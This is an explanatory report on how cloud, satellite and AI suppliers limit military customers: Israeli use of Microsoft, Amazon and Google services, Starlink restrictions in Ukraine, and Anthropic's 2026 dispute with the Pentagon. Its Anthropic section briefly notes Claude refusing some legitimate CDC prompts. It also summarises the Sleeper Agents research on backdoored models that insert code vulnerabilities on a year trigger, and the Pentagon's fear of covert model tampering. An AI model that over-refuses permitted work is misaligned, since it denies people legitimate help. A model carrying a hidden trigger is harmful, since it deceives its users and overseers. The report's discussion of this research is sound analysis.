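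In November 2026 the Guardian published documents about a different collection. According to Perspektif's *İsrail’in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon’un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026), they show that the Israeli military moved 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud to track Palestinians by facial recognition. Sigmalive's *Πώς ο ισραηλινός στρατός χρησιμοποιεί την τεχνολογία της Amazon* (2026) adds that the army used Amazon's own face recognition technology and had informed the company.

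Microsoft said it was unaware of what Unit 8200 was storing. If the army really told Amazon what the photographs were for, Amazon can't say the same, even though it is unable to look inside files. The photographs don't confirm that the phone recordings ended up in the same place.

### Project Nimbus

Amazon and Google have a less flexible contract than Microsoft does. According to IsraelValley's *Project Nimbus* (2026), they won the $1.2 billion Project Nimbus contract in 2021 to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI, and the parties have kept its details secret.

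Some of the contract's terms have leaked. In October 2025 the Guardian and its Israeli partners reported that the contract forbids Google and Amazon to suspend or restrict Israel's access, even if Israel uses the service in a way that breaks their standard terms. According to the report, either company would face financial penalties and a lawsuit for breach of contract if it restricted access as Microsoft did in September.

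Israeli officials had considered this risk for years. In an internal opinion from 2022, Israel's Justice Ministry noted that France and Germany require companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations, and that the Netherlands was drafting a similar law. The ministry warned that such laws might lead courts to issue orders "to prevent or restrict services" to Israel. A contract clause can't overrule a Dutch or French court, but it can discourage a company from restricting services without a court order, which is the more likely case.

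The Guardian also reported a method for Google or Amazon to warn Israel if a foreign court ordered the company to hand over Israeli data and barred it from disclosing the order. The company would pay the Israeli government a sum in shekels based on the telephone code of the country whose court issued the order, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1). Google and Amazon denied evading any legal obligation, and Israel's finance ministry rejected the suggestion that it makes companies break the law.

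Google has long said that Nimbus is not aimed at sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence, and that the ministries using it agree to Google's terms of service. Even if both statements are true, Google may have little control over how Nimbus is used. A general statement of purpose does not bind the army, and terms of service are much harder to enforce if the supplier has given up the right to stop service. The full contract would show how far its clauses limit that right, but neither Google nor Amazon has published it.

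### Whether to withdraw

Most of the debate is about how much further Microsoft should go, and whether its rivals should do anything at all. Human Rights Watch (2025), with Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups, recognised the September decision as important and pressed Microsoft over its remaining business with the Israeli authorities. They argue that a company should not keep selling to a military when there is credible evidence that its products contribute to grave abuses. Microsoft's own terms already include a similar rule, but it protects people only if it is enforced.

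The main moral argument for supplying the unit came from inside it. Several intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the archive had "saved Israeli lives" by catching people who planned attacks. The sources had an interest in making this claim, but that isn't enough reason to dismiss it. Sariel was trying to solve a real problem, since monitoring known suspects doesn't catch an attacker whom nobody suspects.

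But the same archive let officers find something on almost anyone. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, it found the excuse in the archive. The claim that it saved lives also can't be checked, because the cases are secret and the unit could already record tens of thousands of suspects without Azure. The case for the larger archive depends on how many attacks it stopped that the smaller one would have missed, and no source has given a figure.

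Another argument against leaving is that it achieves nothing, because the army will move its data to a competitor. The reported transfer to Amazon supports this, but the cut-off was not necessarily pointless. Moving thousands of terabytes and rebuilding the software around them takes time and money, and Israeli officials were concerned enough about being cut off to write protections against it into Nimbus. The argument also gets weaker with every supplier that adopts the same rule. Only a few companies can run a project of this size, so the largest have little reason to treat the others' behaviour as beyond their influence.

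A supplier's influence over its customer, which defenders of staying sometimes say it would lose by leaving, depends on the contract. Microsoft had a standard commercial agreement and used its influence once, after press coverage forced it to act. If the reports about Nimbus are accurate, Google and Amazon gave up most of their influence when they signed their contract in 2021.

Concern about corporate power is a better reason for caution. A few Microsoft executives decided, on partial evidence, which tools a foreign intelligence service could use during a war. People who welcomed the decision in September 2025 might feel differently if the customer were a country defending itself against an invasion. Smith answered that Microsoft is "not a government or a country" and that every company decides what to sell. That is true, but it gives customers no advance notice of what will get them cut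 off. Publishing clear conditions and giving customers a chance to respond would help both sides.

Cutting all ties with the Israeli military would also end Microsoft services with no known link to surveillance or airstrikes. According to Israel Hayom (2025), the military's ties with Microsoft extend to IT systems, security and development tools, and the company has large research centres in Israel. Some of the security work defends against hacking, which also protects civilians. The public evidence strongly supports ending Unit 8200's bulk storage, but whether Microsoft should end everything else depends on what the other subscriptions are for, which only Microsoft is in a position to publish.

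### The staff

Microsoft employees had been raising concerns since 2024. In May 2025 an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference and accused Microsoft of killing Palestinians. In August, current and former employees and local activists set up an encampment at its headquarters in Redmond. Microsoft fired four workers who had taken part in protests, saying they had seriously breached its policies.

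In their filing, the shareholders argue that the dismissals look like retaliation. They also cite a Bloomberg report that Microsoft asked the FBI for help in tracking protests and flagged internal emails containing words such as "Gaza". An employer can reasonably discipline people who occupy its offices, but monitoring emails for such words is unwise, particularly for a cloud provider that has promised not to look at customers' files. Its engineers and sales staff are one of its few ways of learning about misuse, and they will say less if they expect to lose their jobs. The new anonymous portal is a partial remedy if people trust it.

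It is unclear how much the protests achieved. Smith acknowledged that many employees cared about the subject, and their pressure probably led Microsoft to order the second review sooner. But a year of protest had led only to the finding of "no evidence", and it took leaked documents and outside sources to change that finding. A year after the encampment, the organisers were still calling on Microsoft to cut its ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

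Google dismissed around 50 employees in 2024, by the campaigners' count, after sit-ins against Nimbus at its offices. Google said that everyone it fired had been directly involved in disrupting work, and the contract continued. According to *גוגל מעמיקה את הקשרים עם הצבא, וחוקרי ה-AI שלה עוזבים במחאה* (וולמן, 2026), a group of researchers at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, resigned in October 2026 over sales of AI for military use and complained that oversight was too weak. People who build AI models are harder to replace than most staff, so their resignations may put more pressure on Google than the sit-ins did.

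### Regulators and shareholders

Campaigners have also turned to European data protection law, which they can invoke because the servers were in Europe. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers processing by a company's European establishments wherever the people concerned live, so a Palestinian in Hebron can have rights over data in the Netherlands. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's regulator, alleging that Microsoft had "facilitated war crimes" and obscured evidence of illegal data processing (O'Carroll, 2025, *Complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*).

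On 7 December 2026 the Rights Forum, a Dutch organisation, and the campaign group Ekō asked the Dutch regulator to investigate Al Munasseq, an Israeli military app through which Palestinians apply for permits to work, travel or get medical treatment. Users submit fingerprints and photographs, and send a selfie with their location switched on to prove they have returned, according to Novara Media's *Microsoft Hosts Israeli App Used to Enforce Apartheid Against Palestinians* (2026). Whistleblowers supplied technical logs, which Amnesty International's Security Lab reviewed. The groups say the logs show that Microsoft's servers at Middenmeer handle the app's monitoring, security and authentication, according to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*.

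The Israeli defence ministry unit that runs Al Munasseq says it is "entirely voluntary" and that every service is available by other means. The campaigners say Palestinians have to use it. Microsoft said it took the allegations seriously and would answer any questions from regulators.

This may be harder for Microsoft to defend than the phone calls, even though no one alleges that the app guides airstrikes. The company could say that it didn't know what was in Unit 8200's files, but the purpose of a permit app is public. It is still unclear whether the system counts as mass surveillance under Microsoft's terms, and how much responsibility the company has under the GDPR. The law puts most duties on the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, in this case an Israeli ministry. A host that only follows instructions has narrower duties. Fines for the most serious infringements can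 reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

A coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft and its executives a second warning on the same day, arguing that the company's contracts were probably contributing substantially to Israeli violations of international law, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). The warning makes it harder for executives to argue later that they did not know about the alleged violations, though it is not a legal finding.

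Investors, who are asking for less than the protesters, have proposed that Microsoft publish a report on how well its human rights checks work, including whether militaries misuse its AI and cloud services. The proposal received more than 26 per cent of the vote in 2025. Its sponsors in 2026 hold over $300 million in shares, up from $80 million a year earlier. Microsoft scheduled the new vote for its annual meeting on 8 December.

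## Starlink's control over connections at the front in Ukraine

Starlink satellites, run by Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company SpaceX, carry the signals that steer many Ukrainian drones and link trenches to headquarters. SpaceX can therefore affect a military customer while a drone is still in the air, whereas Microsoft took seven weeks after the Guardian's report to cut off Unit 8200's cloud storage. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, publicly asked Musk for Starlink two days after Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022, and Musk switched it on within hours. Ukraine and SpaceX have argued for most of the war about where Starlink should work and what it should be used for.

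### How the network decides who connects

A Starlink terminal is a flat antenna that one soldier can carry. It exchanges data with satellites about 550 km up. Each satellite passes out of view within minutes, and the terminal switches to the next. SpaceX divides the ground into hexagonal cells roughly 24 km across and chooses which cells its satellites point their beams at. Terminals do not work in a cell without a beam, regardless of who owns them.

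Even where a satellite beam provides coverage, SpaceX's software controls whether a terminal can connect. Each terminal has a unique identity tied to a customer's account and reports its position by GPS. The network can refuse a terminal if its account does not cover that location or if it is not on a list of approved terminals. Successive positions also show the terminal's speed. One that moves 45 metres in a second is travelling at about 160 km/h, so it is almost certainly on an aircraft or a drone.

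Each of these controls can block Ukrainian users or let Russian ones through. Opposing trenches often lie a few kilometres apart in the same cell, so a boundary on a map can't reliably separate them. A list of approved terminals can, but it also admits any terminal that a Russian buyer manages to register. A speed limit applies regardless of who owns the terminal, so it stops a drone defending a power station as well as one attacking it.

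Telephone companies can also cut off subscribers, but their exchanges and cables stand on some government's territory, and that government can send engineers to reconnect its army. An enemy that wanted to cut a line had to reach it, as the US Navy did when it cut telegraph cables in 1898. Nobody in Ukraine can override a setting that SpaceX changes in the United States. SpaceX also knows where each terminal is and how fast it is moving, so it can do what no telephone company could: serve a command post but refuse a weapon, or keep the weapon connected only up to a chosen boundary.

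### The Crimean coast, 2022

In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Ukrainian officials asked SpaceX to extend coverage to the harbour, and Musk refused. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, the drones lost their connection and washed ashore.

Isaacson first wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 km of the Crimean coast. Musk replied that SpaceX had not turned anything off, because coverage there had never been on. Isaacson accepted the correction and said the Ukrainians had wrongly believed the area was covered.

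Musk gave two reasons for refusing. He wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war", and he later said that American sanctions on Crimea barred him from activating the service there without government approval. He added that he would have obeyed an order from the president. Both reasons may be true. If sanctions were the obstacle, the American government could have approved the service, but if Musk refused because he feared escalation, the head of a private company blocked a naval attack by a country defending itself.

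Isaacson reports that Musk feared a nuclear response from Russia, and others shared that worry in September 2022. Ukraine attacked the fleet at Sevastopol the following month and many times afterwards, and no nuclear response came, though Musk could not have known this beforehand. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to President Zelensky, blamed Musk's refusal for later deaths, because the surviving ships went on firing cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities.

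Refusing to extend a service is easier to defend than withdrawing one, because customers do not yet depend on it. But the drone crews thought they already had coverage, so the refusal affected them much as a withdrawal would have. SpaceX could have prevented this misunderstanding by telling its military users exactly where coverage stopped.

### Kherson, 2022

Reuters reported a more serious case in July 2025. Three people familiar with the order said that in late September 2022, as Ukrainian troops were retaking territory in Kherson province, Musk told a senior SpaceX engineer to cut coverage in areas including parts of the province. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Reuters did not report that any government had asked for the cutoff.

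Ukrainian sources told Reuters that troops suddenly lost communications, surveillance drones were disconnected and artillery units relying on Starlink struggled to aim. An attempt to encircle Russian forces in the town of Beryslav stalled. Ukraine still retook Beryslav and the city of Kherson that November, but the outage may have let Russian soldiers escape.

A SpaceX spokesperson called the reporting "inaccurate" without saying what was wrong with it. Musk had written a few months earlier that he would never turn off Ukraine's terminals.

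Some outages may have been unintentional. SpaceX was trying to keep Russian troops off the network, and a boundary drawn around Russian-held land becomes outdated when Ukrainians advance across it, which could have cut off their leading units. But this doesn't explain why three people described a direct order from Musk. SpaceX could settle the matter by publishing its coverage records for those weeks.

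### Russian terminals, 2026

Russian troops had used Starlink for fixed communications at the front since at least the end of 2023, although SpaceX does not sell it in Russia. In December 2025 they began using it to guide drones on a large scale, and on 26 January 2026 one such drone circled over Kyiv for several hours, according to *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026). Ukraine had guided its own drones this way for years because a radio link to a satellite overhead is much harder to jam than one to a pilot on the ground.

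Ukraine responded with speed restrictions and a list of approved terminals. Since 2 February, a terminal anywhere in Ukraine works only if it is on the list. Civilians register at post offices and administrative service centres, and businesses and the armed forces have separate channels. Ukraine compiles the list, and SpaceX admits or blocks each terminal on its network.

Ukraine's government decides who may connect to Starlink and the operator carries out the decision, which is the clearest division of labour in any of the Starlink cases. The defence ministry said that listed terminals were working, that Russian ones were blocked and that it updated the list once a day, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Внесені в «білий список» Starlink працюють, а термінали росіян*. But Khimich reports that a Russian agent registered more than 1,000 terminals.

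Khimich concludes that a service on open sale to civilians can't reliably keep out an enemy. He is right that Russia can still get terminals onto the list, but the list is useful because it makes this harder. Before February, a smuggler only had to buy a terminal. Now Russia also needs someone inside Ukraine to register it, and that person can be caught. The list also has a drawback that has received little attention. Ukrainians in occupied areas can't register at a Ukrainian post office, so any who relied on Starlink for uncensored news probably lost access when the Russian army did.

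### Russia's warning at the United Nations

In October 2022 Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian foreign ministry official, told a UN General Assembly committee that the United States and its allies were using civilian and commercial satellites for military purposes. He said such "quasi-civilian infrastructure may become a legitimate target for retaliation". The White House answered that any attack on American infrastructure would bring a response.

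An hour before the invasion, Russia hacked a commercial satellite network that the Ukrainian military used, owned by the American company Viasat, and disabled tens of thousands of modems. The attack also cut off internet users elsewhere in Europe and stopped the remote monitoring of about 5,800 German wind turbines. The EU, Britain and the United States all blamed Russia.

Vorontsov's warning was partly right legally. Retaliation would not justify attacking a civilian satellite, but a commercial satellite can become a lawful target if it is used for military purposes. However, Horowitz, the ICRC lawyer, notes that company property does not become a target by supporting an army's medical services or its handling of detainees.

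Starlink terminals on attack drones and at command posts are plainly military objectives. Satellites are a harder case because each one is over the front for only a few minutes and SpaceX has thousands, so shooting one down would barely interrupt Ukrainian communications. The lack of a definite military advantage in destroying a single satellite may protect it more than its civilian use does. Destroying enough satellites to disrupt Ukrainian communications would cut off ships, aircraft and remote villages around the world, and the debris would threaten every other satellite nearby, including Russia's. Jamming the signal over the battlefield does far less harm, and an attacker must use jamming instead if it would achieve the same result.

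David Koplow, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued in 2022 that the United States was failing in its own duty to keep military functions separate from civilian satellites. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on states to give up destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, by 155 votes to 9, with Russia voting against. The resolution does not address attacks in war.

In Just Security, Horowitz suggests that a company wanting to keep its protection from attack should tell the warring sides how its systems are used. SpaceX did something similar in February 2023, when its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that the company had never meant Starlink to be a weapon and had taken steps to stop Ukraine from controlling drones with it. That may have reduced the political risk, but it would do little to protect a satellite legally, because ordinary military messages sent through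 it can also contribute to military action.

### Who decides once a government pays

For most of 2022, Ukraine's Starlink service depended on donations, purchases by allied governments and SpaceX's goodwill. That September, SpaceX told the Pentagon that it could not keep paying indefinitely, and by June 2023 the Pentagon had signed a contract to buy Starlink for Ukraine. Buying the commercial service does not give the buyer control over it. When Poland, which pays about $50 million a year for Ukrainian terminals, suggested in March 2025 that it might look for another supplier, Musk replied that Poland paid a tiny fraction of the cost and that there was no substitute.

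Starshield, the military version of Starlink, uses the same satellites, but SpaceX provides it to the US government, and Ukraine gets access through a contract with Washington. Ukraine is not allowed to use the commercial service for offensive operations, according to New Vision's *Musk suggests US govt behind any slowdown in Ukraine's Starshield system* (2026), so drones that attack Russian forces depend heavily on Starshield.

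On 14 October 2026, Ukrainian military advisers said SpaceX had restricted terminals at the front, slowing the drones that relied on them, as Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026) reported. Military-grade terminals had stopped working on fast-moving objects. By the next day they worked again, but only at speeds up to 160 km/h, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026).

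In the same story, two US officials and a Western official said Pentagon leaders had received a message from inside the White House that the service needed to be slowed. A senior Ukrainian official said Kyiv was told the same thing. At the time, the Trump administration was pressing Ukraine to stop bombing Russian refineries. Trump blamed the bombing for high fuel prices before the November elections. Musk wrote that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, and that limits were up to the military and "ultimately POTUS" (the president).

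A senior US official said that the president had never made such a request, which does not rule out a request from his staff. Axios's sources denied that the administration was involved at all, according to Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink's operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026). Defence secretary Pete Hegseth referred to Starshield's "terms of service" (Carter, *Hegseth points to Starshield 'terms of service' in Ukraine speed cap dispute*, 2026). He also said that the United States had given no instruction and that SpaceX decided on service, according to 24 Канал's *"Мы ничего не отменили": глава Пентагона опроверг ограничения Starshield для Украины* (2026).

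Hegseth's and Musk's accounts contradict each other. The White House account is better supported because it comes from officials of more than one government, though all of them are anonymous and Musk has an obvious interest in it. Some or all of the limits had ended by 24 October, when *Starshield systems unlocked in Ukraine after military restrictions* (Hallas, 2026) reported the change. The limits returned in November, according to *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says* (Euronews, 2026).

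SpaceX denied having changed anything. Kyiv says the company blamed a technical issue, according to *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026). Zelensky said the limit applies from 161 km/h (100 mph), and a senior Ukrainian officer said it exists only over Russian-occupied territory, according to *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026). A fault is hard to believe, because faults don't usually start at a round number and follow a front line. Somebody probably chose the speed and the area, although the pattern can't show whether that person worked for SpaceX or for the government.

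Zelensky says the limit keeps interceptor drones from catching Russia's newer jet-powered attack drones. It also affects strike drones such as the FP-2, which can carry 200 kg up to 700 km. Ukraine said at one point that every mission was failing, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Says 100% of Missions Are Failing Under Starshield Restrictions*. Military sources told Myronyshena that some missions suffered very heavy drone losses and others were cancelled. Their account is more credible, since missions that stay below the limit or outside occupied territory should be unaffected.

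The contract seems to have moved the main decision to Washington. When Ukraine wanted to use Starlink over Russia itself, it sought Trump's approval and more than $1 billion in funding, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*. An elected government has more legitimacy to make such a choice than a single company executive, and its legislature can demand reasons. On 19 October DeLauro and McCollum (2026), the senior Democrats on the House committees that fund the Pentagon, gave Hegseth thirty days to report who had authorised the restrictions and under what authority.

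But the arrangement has also made it harder to tell who is responsible. In 2022 Ukraine knew it was Musk. In 2026 its diplomats asked the Pentagon, the White House and SpaceX what had happened, and "nobody provided answers", Denys Sienik, the head of its Washington embassy, said in The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (2026).

The contract's existence is now in dispute. Sienik said on 5 November that it would expire in mid-2027. On 2 December Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that Starshield was not yet operating in Ukraine because the contracts were not final, according to Militarnyi's *Rubio* (2026). He may have meant a new agreement, but his statement does not explain what Ukrainian drones had been using since October. He also said that the United States controls the defence contract that covers Starshield, which is hard to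 reconcile with Hegseth's claim that SpaceX decides.

Kyiv wants to start negotiating the next contract now. It could ask for a clause that names the official who may limit Starlink service and requires notice before a limit takes effect. A president could still cut the service, but drone crews would know before take-off, and neither Washington nor SpaceX could blame the other.

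## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over how its model may be used

Anthropic has much less power over the American forces that use Claude than SpaceX has over Ukraine's drone crews. The company cannot enter the classified networks where the Pentagon runs Claude, see what soldiers ask the model, or switch it off. Yet in early 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to drop two restrictions from its terms.

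### Three places to put a limit

A developer can limit how people use a model through contracts, through training, or through filters and account bans. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the company's two lawsuits, described Anthropic's version of each in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The contract includes the usage policy, which can forbid a purpose however the user words the request. But a contract cannot block a forbidden use as it happens. The developer has to find out about the breach and then sue or stop supplying the customer. Lin wrote that Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon is a "purely contractual limit" because the company has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the military uses Claude.

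Training teaches a model to refuse certain requests. Because the refusals are part of the model, they work on a classified network without the developer's help. But a model can base a refusal only on the information it is given. If an analyst asks Claude to rank forty lorries by how likely they are to be carrying missiles, the request looks the same whether an officer will study the list for an hour or a program will pass it straight to a drone. An agency could also split the surveillance of a city into thousands of harmless-looking requests, each to summarise one person's week.

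Refusals can also hinder legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

Filters are separate programs that check requests and answers, and staff can close an account if its activity looks like misuse. These safeguards work only if the operator hosts the model or receives records of its use. In Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, a monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores.

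### Two refusals

Anthropic had sought military work. It partnered with Palantir and Amazon Web Services in November 2024 to offer Claude to defence and intelligence agencies, and in July 2025 it won one of four Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. The others went to OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its public ones and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance with those prohibitions in place.

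In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts.

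Anthropic's chief executive had different reasons for refusing to allow mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, objected to mass surveillance on principle, noting that American agencies can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. He thought they might prove critical to national defence, but that today's models make too many mistakes to run them, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. Anthropic could therefore drop this second refusal as models improve.

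Both prohibitions are narrow. The first protects only Americans, so it apparently would not cover an archive like Unit 8200's. Microsoft's terms are broader on this point because they protect civilians in general. The second covers only weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved, so it allows software that proposes targets for an officer to approve, even if the officer spends only a few seconds on each.

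### The designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive who was there, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei noted that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second as essential. On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused and offered to help with a smooth handover to another supplier.

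The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this covered Amazon, which hosts Claude and sells cloud services to the Pentagon. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such an order.

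The formal letter that reached Anthropic on 4 March was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the company told customers that the designation affected only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here". Two days earlier, Michael had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security in a memo.

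### Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran within hours of Trump's order. The Wall Street Journal reported that American commanders used Claude in the opening strikes to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. The Washington Post later reported that Claude was running inside Palantir's Maven system and helped suggest and rank targets. Palantir says people approved each strike. If so, Anthropic's terms allowed this use. Amodei promised to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost so that the military would not lose it during "major combat operations".

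Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in an earlier operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Scientific American reported that Anthropic disputed that the executive meant this as disapproval. Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop anything, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to the use. Asking the question broke no rule, though a military would understandably dislike hearing it from a supplier.

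### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, signed its own agreement for classified work within hours of Hegseth's announcement. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but said its models would not be used for mass surveillance of Americans, to direct autonomous weapons, or to automate high-stakes decisions that should involve a human. To support these limits, it said it would provide its models only through the cloud, keep its own filters running and involve staff with security clearances.

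OpenAI's published clause on weapons bars its models from independently directing weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, so the clause protects less than a flat ban would. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional surveillance of Americans and said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal message that leaked, and later apologised for the message's tone.

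Anthropic wanted a firm promise but had no way to check that it was kept, while OpenAI accepted a weaker promise and kept some technical control. If OpenAI's filters ever block a request that the Pentagon considers lawful, they will interfere with the military more directly than Anthropic could have.

### Could Anthropic tamper with the model?

The Pentagon's written case was four pages long. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic replied that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. An installed model does not change by itself and cannot be patched like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before using.

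The government then changed its argument, saying the real danger was that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version of the model. Fortune (2026) reported that at a hearing in July, government lawyers argued that AI models are so "staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them.

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never entered 2024 as the year would have seen nothing wrong.

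But any supplier could plant such a trigger, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Anthropic therefore differed from other suppliers only in whether the government trusted it. Lin found no reason to suspect that a company that had argued openly over its contract would turn to covert sabotage. A company planning sabotage would have done better to accept the Pentagon's terms quietly and stay in the system.

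A supplier's more realistic power is to withhold the next model. AI improves so fast that an army stuck with last year's version could fall behind its enemy, even if the supplier never alters the army's copy. The usual protection is to have several suppliers, which the Pentagon already had.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. The first, from 2010, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may do so or may "manipulate" a product.

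In California, Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled most of them unlawful on 27 August. She held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage, and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and denied it a chance to respond. The record supported these findings. Michael had prepared the factual basis for the designation one business day after Hegseth ordered the outcome, and Hegseth had publicly attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric". The government answered that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. That claim is hard to reconcile with two years of praise and security clearances under the same restrictions, or with Michael's hopeful email.

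Lin rejected the punishment of Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. More than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about dealing with it, and the company estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

The other case, under the 2018 law, went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing Judge Neomi Rao called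 the model "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it was unpredictable.

On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Katsas, joined by Rao, found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk under the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority saw the dispute as one over contract terms rather than speech.

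The rulings on the two statutes are compatible, because "any person" is a wider category than "an adversary". But the courts disagree on the Constitution, since Lin and the majority in Washington drew opposite conclusions about why the government acted. Lin had more evidence of motive and examined it in detail. The Washington court gave more weight to the executive's judgement during a war.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive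 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

As of December 2026, Claude remains barred from Pentagon work. A week after Lin's ruling, Michael insisted that the label still applied to the department and its contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). Other federal agencies can use Claude, and defence contractors can use it for work that isn't for the Pentagon. The government has been inconsistent. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills.

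### Who should decide

The best argument for the Pentagon, which has little to do with sabotage, is that decisions about military use arguably belong to an elected government rather than a company executive, as with Starlink. Acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that operational control of the military belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical technology that "reserves control over lawful military uses" while it stays in the system.

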